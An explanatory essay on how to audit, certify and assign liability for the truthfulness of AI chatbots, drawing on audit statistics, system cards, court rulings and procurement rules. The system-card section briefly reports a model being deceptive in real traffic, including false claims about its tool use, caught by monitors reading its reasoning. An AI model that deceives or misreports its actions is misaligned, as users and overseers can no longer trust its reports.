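### Auditing live answers

The checks described so far detect changes to the system but not changes in what passengers ask, so the railway also needs experts to check a random sample of real answers. The experts pick these answers after the chatbot has written them, so, unlike in a test before release, nothing in the question can reveal that the answer will be checked.

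Suppose the certificate's limit is 1% and experts check 300 random answers each week, which takes about 15 hours. If the chatbot is exactly at its limit, they will find three false answers a week on average. They will often find five or six by chance, but the probability of finding nine or more is about 0.4%. If the railway looks at only one week's results, nine false answers are therefore strong evidence that the error rate has risen above 1%.

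It looks every week, though, and each look is another opportunity for bad luck. If every weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

Errors come in whole numbers, so the railway can't set the weekly risk at exactly 5%. These are the nearest practical rules, along with how long each takes to notice that the error rate has doubled:

| Alarm when the week's errors reach | False alarm in a given week | False alarm in a year | Average wait if the rate rises to 2% |
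|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.3% | 82% | 2.5 weeks |
| 9 | 0.4% | 17% | 7 weeks |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5% | 12 weeks |

With the strictest rule, false alarms are rare, but passengers may get twice the promised number of false answers for three months. The rule is slow because it ignores evidence from earlier weeks, so six errors every week for two months would not set it off.

A running test keeps that evidence. The auditor starts with a score of 1, doubles it for every false answer and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 for every true one. These factors compare how probable each result is at a 2% error rate and at 1%. If the chatbot's true rate is 1%, the average factor is:

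0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The score then does not tend to grow, and at any lower error rate it tends to shrink. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The railway can therefore check the score every week, or after every answer, and raise the alarm if it reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm over the whole life of the certificate is at most 5%.

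A week with three errors multiplies the score by about 0.4, a week with six by 3.2, and a week with nine by 27. Three weeks in a row with six errors would take the score from 1 to 34 and raise the alarm. If the error rate is 2% from the start, the alarm comes after three or four weeks on average.

Good weeks lower the score, which makes the test slower to detect a later decline. After ten weeks with three errors each, the score is below 0.0001, and if the chatbot then gets worse, the score takes about another ten weeks to reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it ends a week below 1. This changes the guarantee, because the railway will eventually get a false alarm, but the average number of weeks before one is at least the alarm level. With the level at 520, that is at least ten years, and the test detects a doubled error rate in about six weeks, whenever the doubling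 happens.

### Complaints and incident records

If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week, the auditors never see 97% of them. Complaints can reveal rare, serious errors in the answers they miss. When one passenger reports a false promise about season tickets, staff can search the logs for everyone else who got it.

Complaints can't give an error rate. Suppose 40 passengers complain in a month in which the chatbot gave 40,000 answers. If one misled passenger in ten complains, 400 answers were false, or 1%. If only one in 100 complains, 4,000 were false, or 10%. Passengers are also more likely to complain about some errors than others. A passenger wrongly promised a refund will notice when no money arrives, but one wrongly refused may never find out.

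Public incident records also have the problem that nobody knows how often people used the systems. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Charlotin, lists court decisions worldwide in which a judge found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-fabricated material, typically fake citations. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor.

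A fake citation gets onto this list only if a lawyer or litigant files it, somebody notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The list is partly crowd-sourced, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin also leaves out mere allegations and doesn't try to track every fake citation. The total is therefore a minimum, and it can't be converted into a rate per AI-assisted filing because the number of those filings is unknown.

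Even the trend is hard to interpret. The database had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* counted 939 entries from before 2026, so more than 200 of them must have been added late. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that court cases with AI errors fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. If that research relies on a record with similar delays, part of the fall may disappear as late entries are added. Even a real fall could mean that lawyers had started checking their citations, with no change in the AI systems.

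The individual cases are more useful to a tester than the total. In one Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a brief that a lawyer had drafted with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. A test made up of single questions would miss this failure, so a tester who read about the case could add conversations in which a user points out an error and asks the system to fix it.

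### What developers report about real traffic

AI developers can sample their users' conversations to check for falsehoods, but outsiders normally can't. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show how much the measured rate of falsehoods depends on the method.

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, a language model with web access checked answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. Human reviewers agreed with this judge on 75% of claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. The results are in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

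| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, describes the same kind of test. The news site AIgazine reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of responses. It gives new figures of 1.1% and 7.3% for the older GPT-5 Thinking. So for a model with the same name, the share of wrong claims had fallen by three quarters since August, while the share of responses with a major error had risen by half.

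Better answers can't easily explain both changes. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the judge or the way it splits answers into claims, and it also retests older models in their latest versions. Plotting August's 4.5% and December's 0.8% on one line would show a more than fivefold improvement in four months, but the December figures alone show a much smaller one, from 1.1% to 0.8%.

The December card also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. The traffic came from users who received the model in a trial before its release, and monitors read the model's reasoning to detect deception. The figure includes false claims about tools and overconfident answers as well as invented facts, so it isn't a rate of falsehoods.

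In 2026 OpenAI changed its main factuality test to conversations in which users had flagged an error. These are harder than average, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the results "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production", though they are still useful for comparing models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But GPT-5.5 also made more claims in each response, so only 3% fewer of its responses contained an error, and a user who reads whole answers would hardly have noticed the improvement.

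OpenAI also forecasts a new model's behaviour by taking past conversations and having the model write its own version of the last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the forecast rate of fabricated facts as very low, though the judge for that category is less precise than the others. When OpenAI checked this method on an older model, the typical forecast for misleading behaviour was off by a factor of 1.5. It couldn't check the forecasts from its previous card because it had since changed the method.

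Outsiders can try to make the same forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) compared such forecasts with rates from about 200,000 real conversations per model and found them accurate to within a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to tool use than for the rest. Fabricated facts are one of the six, so a certifier measuring how often a system invents facts still needs access to the real conversations.

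When a tester has to revise a test, they should run the old and new versions once on the same system to see how much the revision itself changes the error rate. Suppose the railway's chatbot has an error rate of 1.2% on the old test and 1.9% on a harder new one. If the next version of the chatbot gets 1.6% on the new test, it has improved, but a chart that joined the two tests would show its error rate rising from 1.2% to 1.6%. The tester should start a new line on the chart at the revision and print both figures for the chatbot version that was run on both tests.

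### Expiry and suspension

Every certificate should have an expiry date, because these checks will miss some changes. Six months seems about right for a chatbot built on a leading model. OpenAI published system cards for new flagship models in April, July and September 2026, followed by the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so a certificate valid for two years could outlast several generations of the model it describes.

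Renewal needn't require a new test if nothing has changed. Six months of weekly audits cover 7,800 answers. If 60 were false, the exact upper bound on the false-answer rate is about 0.95%, which meets the 1% limit with better evidence than most original tests provide. The experts should also check that their reference answers are still right.

The certifier should suspend the certificate before it expires in any of these cases:

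- The served system's hash or version doesn't match the certified one.
- An output comparison fails and the supplier can't explain why.
- The running audit reaches its alarm level.
- The railway misses two weekly audits in a row, since it could otherwise avoid an alarm by not looking.
- Someone discovers that the original test was faulty.

The last case is realistic. OpenAI set up a health benchmark wrongly when testing GPT-6 Astra, corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them, and recorded the correction in a public change log. A certificate needs a similar log so that anyone who relied on the old figure can learn that it was corrected.

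During a suspension, the railway can keep the chatbot running but has to stop advertising the certified rate. To get the certificate back after an audit alarm, it should find the cause, fix it and pass a test with new questions. One good week isn't enough, because a chatbot whose error rate has doubled to 2% still has about a 15% chance of making three or fewer errors in the next 300 answers.

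## Who issues certificates and who answers for false ones

Somebody has to sign the railway's certificate, and somebody ought to lose money if it is wrong. As of December 2026, no organisation appears to issue a certificate of truthfulness with a stated domain, error rate and confidence level, so the railway can't simply buy one.

The nearest substitutes don't certify how often a model is wrong. An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that certificate covers the company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still run a chatbot that gets refund deadlines wrong. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closer because it requires outside tests for hallucination. It also covers security, privacy and safety, and passing doesn't commit a company to a particular error rate.

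Six kinds of organisation could stand behind a truthfulness claim:

| Who | What they can see | What they want | What happens if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or operator | Everything, including real conversations | A low figure to advertise | Customers or consumer-protection officials may take action |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the client agrees to show | To be hired again | Loss of reputation, and in some countries damages |
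| Standards body | Usually nothing about a particular system | Agreement among members, many of them companies | It revises the standard |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | To avoid scandals, with limited staff | It can fine the company but seldom pays anything itself |
| Buyer | Its own use of the system, and what the contract provides | A system that works, and no embarrassment over the purchase | It can end the contract or claim money back |
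| Insurer | What the applicant discloses, and any tests it requires | Premiums that exceed the claims | It pays |

The developer knows the most about the system and has the least incentive to be frank about it. The insurer is the only party that automatically loses money if it is too optimistic, but it knows little about the system unless it insists on a test.

### Who pays the auditor

If the railway chooses and pays its auditor, a lenient auditor will get more work than a strict one. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how inaccurate pollution audits were in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent checks found that 59% did.

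For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories also polluted less, presumably because their owners could no longer count on a favourable report.

All of this would be easy to copy for chatbots, especially the repeat measurements. Suppose an auditor finds 25 false answers among the railway's 1,000 but reports only 10, turning a clear failure into a pass at the 2% limit. A second tester who spends five hours rechecking 100 of the answers marked true has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 15 hidden ones. One such answer could be an honest mistake, so it should lead to a larger recheck before anyone accuses the auditor of fraud.

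The law is a weaker check on auditors, because courts disagree about what a certifier owes to people who relied on its certificate without paying for it. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed one patient's claim against TÜV in 2017, but a French appeal court held TÜV liable in 2021. A truthfulness certificate should therefore state who may rely on it and how much the certifier will pay if the testing was negligent.

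### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

The best-known dispute over an advertised hallucination rate involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that had certified itself. It sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. By September 2024 the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000.

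Those two rates are the same number written two ways, and the press and lawyers have quoted both without a unit. If the company meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries, its 5.4 million summaries would contain at most about 54. If it meant one per 100,000 statements and each summary had 20 statements, the limit would be about 1,080. A hospital also needed to know what counted as a "severe" hallucination and who had checked the roughly 300,000 error-free cases that such a claim requires.

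Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. He relied on the state's ordinary law against deceptive trade practices, which needed no special rules for AI. In September 2024 the two sides signed an agreement that runs for five years. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) sets out the main terms:

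- Pieces must not misrepresent its products.
- If it advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, or else hire an independent auditor.
- It must give customers documentation of the product's purpose, the type of data and models behind it, and its known or reasonably knowable limitations and harmful uses.

Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes. The company admitted nothing, telling HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, and pointed out that his office could rescind it after a year.

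The agreement settled a dispute about advertising without establishing the real error rate, so nobody outside Pieces knows whether the claim was true. Its disclosure terms are still useful, because a hospital that knows how the rate was defined and measured can at least work out what it covers. The terms would have been much stronger if they had required Pieces to publish the number of summaries checked and errors found.

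Hospitals have the patient records needed to test such a claim, but some had mixed incentives. Two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, were prominent participants in a $25 million investment in Pieces that the company announced about a week before the settlement. A hospital group that owns part of its supplier has less reason to publicise the supplier's errors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, has since acted against other accuracy claims. In April 2025 it accused Workado, whose software detects AI-written text, of falsely advertising 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, independent testing found the software 53% accurate on general text, hardly better than chance, because the company had trained the model only on academic writing. The final order imposes no fine, but it bars Workado from advertising an accuracy rate unless it has reliable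 evidence when it makes the claim. DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", paid $193,000 after the FTC said the company had never tested whether its product performed like a human lawyer.

The Workado case is a better model than the Texas case for handling a false certificate, because the FTC compared the advertised rate with a measured one and could explain the difference. All three cases concerned a company's claims about its AI system, whereas a court in Munich had to decide who was responsible for statements an AI system generated.

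### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026, people who searched Google for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. It began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, frequent name changes and bills for services nobody had ordered, and included advice to customers not to pay unjustified demands.

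The AI had mixed up the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first page it cited, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. Eight days later a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

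The judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), is a preliminary injunction in favour of the publisher and a subsidiary. It forbids Google from repeating eight claims about the main publisher, including the alleged fraud and the links to the other companies, and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German courts have long treated a search engine as a pointer to other people's pages, liable only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. An overview answers the question in its own words and under its own headings, and this one contained claims that appeared in none of its sources, so the judges concluded that these were Google's own statements. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims, and the judges reasoned that many victims would have nobody to sue if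 Google had to remove only obvious violations.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

The publishers won only part of their case. According to PPC Land, they failed to prove that a claim about their working with a debt collector was false, and another sentence they objected to didn't appear in either overview. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs. The judges didn't decide whether Google has any duty to check an overview before somebody complains, because these publishers had already complained twice.

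Google first responded that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It then announced an appeal and told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, 2026). The parties settled before a higher court ruled, and neither would say whether the settlement included a payment (Xataka, *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*).

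Other German courts have split:

- In September 2025 a Hamburg court had already attributed an AI Overview directly to Google, in a case about invented customer complaints. Google isn't liable for every slip, but it has to act once the victim shows that a statement is false (etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026)).
- In June 2026 a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a new form of search result. A perfume company had objected to overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations, and it lost.
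- In September 2026 a court in Aachen followed Munich. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions at greater length, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. He explained the mistake to Google on the day he learned of it, and Google declined to act, according to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*.

In the Berlin case, the overview had repeated its sources accurately, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* makes this point but adds that the courts still describe the same product in incompatible ways. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may clarify the matter in a separate unfair competition case from Hamm (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). No US court has directly decided whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users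 post, also covers text written by an AI model.

### Liability for one falsehood or for a rate

Google's reply about the "overwhelming majority" did not answer the question, because a defamation court judges particular sentences rather than overall accuracy. The AI start-up Oumi found that AI Overviews answered 91% of its test questions correctly, but even 99.9% would not have helped the publisher. A certificate only limits how often a system is wrong, so a company can hold a valid one and still lose a lawsuit over one of the false answers it allows for.

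The Munich judges also used a different standard from the one Evans and colleagues proposed for negligent falsehoods. They found it enough that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, and didn't ask whether other AI systems would have avoided the mistake.

Lawsuits can reach errors that no test is likely to find. A tester could draw 10,000 random searches and never come across Verlagshaus24. The publisher found the error because it had a strong interest in its own name, and it could prove that it had no connection with the other companies.

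However, suing helps only people who know they have been harmed and can afford to sue. Suppose one misled passenger in 1,000 sues and each case costs the railway £5,000. A false answer then costs the railway £5 on average. That may be much less than the passenger lost, and paying for the cases may be cheaper than fixing the chatbot.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a case similar to the railway's. Air Canada's chatbot had told a man travelling after his grandmother's death that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded the man about C$650 in damages. We can't tell from the case how many other passengers got the same wrong answer and gave up.

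Companies can also respond to liability by answering less. Search Engine Journal suggests that platforms might stop generating answers about private individuals and small companies. That would reduce lawsuits, but nobody would notice the loss of useful answers unless somebody also reported the answer rate.

The railway needs both the certificate, which shows passengers how often to expect a false answer, and the passengers' right to sue, which gives a remedy to those who receive one. A certifier should insist that the company not use the certificate as a defence against individual claims.

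### The duty to declare accuracy in Europe

The European Union's AI Act goes some way towards requiring a published figure. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a welfare benefit. Their providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

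The Act doesn't say what level of accuracy is appropriate or how to measure it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could declare 94% accuracy, meaning agreement with human recruiters, who might be wrong. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside auditor. Authorities can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

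Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing technical standards that are supposed to fill in the details, including on accuracy and robustness. Once the European Commission has formally accepted a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards fell far behind schedule, which was a main reason for postponing the duties. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

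The refund chatbot and a general assistant that answers questions about the news probably aren't high-risk. The Act also doesn't give victims of a false answer an obvious way to sue. The Munich judges held that under the Act, victims can only file a complaint with the authorities, although the judges used its definition of a "provider" when they found Google responsible.

A declared accuracy figure, like the disclosures Texas required of Pieces, would still be useful evidence for a buyer. It becomes a certificate only if the standard fixes the denominator, the sampling and the confidence level, and someone other than the provider checks the result.

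### Warranties and insurance

A buyer who can't check a supplier's claim can ask the supplier to back it with money. For example, the supplier might promise to refund part of the railway's fee if the error rate exceeds 2%. An honest supplier with a good chatbot loses little by making this promise, but one that invented its figure will be reluctant to make it. An insurer can take over the supplier's risk for a premium.

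The contract must specify what triggers payment. A liability policy pays when a customer has a valid claim over a false answer. A performance warranty pays when measured accuracy falls below the promised level, even if nobody has complained. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold performance guarantees for AI since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that combines the two triggers. It covers legal claims over an AI tool's mistakes if the tool has performed worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment.

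Under that kind of policy, the insurer pays nothing if a chatbot was right 95% of the time when assessed and still is, even if one of its wrong answers is very expensive. Whether such a policy would have paid for Air Canada's mistake depends on how often the airline's chatbot was expected to be wrong, which nobody has published.

A warranty also needs a rule that allows for chance in the test sample. Suppose an independent tester checks 1,000 random answers each quarter, and the supplier pays if at least 28 are false. If the chatbot's true error rate is exactly 2%, the supplier will have to pay about 5% of the time. If the rate rises to 3%, the supplier will still avoid paying in about a third of quarters. A lower threshold would make the supplier pay more often when the rate is too high, but also more often when it is still 2%, so the two sides will bargain over the threshold and the price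 will reflect the result.

Insurers need a measured rate because they can't set a premium without one. The railway's chatbot gives about 520,000 answers a year. Suppose one false answer in ten leads to a payment, and the average payment is £40:

| Highest error rate compatible with the evidence | Claims in a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | £20,800 |
| 2% | £41,600 |
| 45% | £936,000 |

The last row uses the worst-case bound for a pilot with 75 perfect answers about only five documents. An insurer with only that pilot to go on would have to charge an extremely high premium, refuse cover or rely on a guess. A proper test would save the railway far more in premiums than it costs.

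Even with a good estimate of the rate, an insurer can face many claims at once. A car insurer can assume that most of its customers won't crash on the same day. But if 50 transport companies use the same model and an update makes it misread deadlines, all 50 may claim in the same month. The model's insurer can limit its losses by capping its total payments or by requiring customers to test each update before installing it. Testing is better for passengers, who gain nothing from the cap.

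Insurance also covers only losses that somebody can claim for. If a model wrongly tells a passenger that she has no right to a refund and she believes it, she won't file a claim, so the insurer has little financial reason to prevent the error. A warranty based on random audits counts that answer like any other, because the audits don't depend on claims.

### "Truth-seeking" as a condition of US government contracts

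The US government is already trying to buy truthful AI, though without a measured rate of falsehoods. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. Under the truth-seeking principle, models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025).

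*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the executive order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their rules for new contracts and give staff a way to report answers that violate them. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It relies mainly on transparency, according to Kraus's *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). Vendors also have to measure political bias and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

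Agencies have begun to carry this out. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff instructions in May. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had drafted a contract clause that included the two principles and gave the government the right to use the AI for any lawful purpose (Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026)). Contractors objected to the draft's breadth. The version GSA published in June drops the broad right of use and requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal in August, when the contractors' association sent in further comments.

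Supporters see this as an ordinary purchasing decision. The order gives the example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when people asked for pictures of them. The developer had caused these inaccuracies by trying to make the pictures more diverse. It's reasonable for a government not to want such a system to write its reports.

Critics object that the order itself takes a political side. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that models must not favour, but no conservative equivalent. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley called the order viewpoint discrimination. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist it, arguing that they would change what their models tell everyone in order to keep federal contracts.

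The rule's main weakness as a truthfulness standard is its vagueness. It doesn't specify an error rate, a set of questions or an agreed judge, so one official could report an answer about the causes of climate change or the effects of immigration as a violation while another praised the same answer for its objectivity. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is better, because an evaluator can test it on questions where the evidence is incomplete. A vendor can't know in advance whether it complies with the rest of the rule, so its safest course is to guess which answers the current administration would prefer.

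### Keeping the judges independent

The order makes an old worry about truthfulness standards more concrete. Whoever decides which AI statements count as false gains some influence over what a billion users read, and governments, companies and activists will all want that power. Any of them might capture the process just by choosing which topics to test, appointing the experts who write the reference answers, or investigating only unfriendly companies, without anybody announcing an official truth.

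Evaluators can also come under investigation. NewsGuard, a company that tests chatbots on false news claims, has long faced accusations of bias against conservative websites. In 2025 the FTC demanded its internal documents, and in February 2026 NewsGuard sued the agency, arguing that the investigation violated its freedom of speech. Whichever side is right, the expense of such disputes may deter other companies from rating the truthfulness of AI.

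In 2021, Evans and colleagues took this danger into account. They wanted standards to catch only egregious falsehoods, so that AI systems could still differ where reasonable people do, and to apply only to AI systems, not to human speech. Limiting standards to egregious falsehoods helps with many statements, but people also disagree about which falsehoods are egregious.

A narrow domain offers better protection. People of any politics can agree that the railway's conditions of carriage settle the deadline for a refund. Before starting, a certifier could check for this agreement by asking two panels, one chosen by each of two rival parties, to mark the same 500 answers, and publishing both error rates. The panels should find nearly identical rates on refunds. If they found 2% and 15% on immigration policy, the certifier shouldn't issue a certificate there, or should restrict it to questions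 with a source both panels accept, such as official statistics on visas.

The certifier should also publish the reference answers, the names of the people who wrote them and any dissent, at least once the test questions are retired. Outsiders could then see whether a disputed reference answer changed the result. A company that fails needs to be able to appeal to people who had no part in the original decision.

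The discussion of *Truthful AI* suggests competition between evaluators, which is a good defence against a captured government office. But if the companies choose, they will go to the most lenient evaluator, which brings back the problem from Gujarat. The buyers could choose instead, since they bear the consequences of the chatbot's answers. Where a regulator requires a certificate, it could accredit several evaluators with different backers and assign one at random, so that neither the company nor the government chooses the evaluator.
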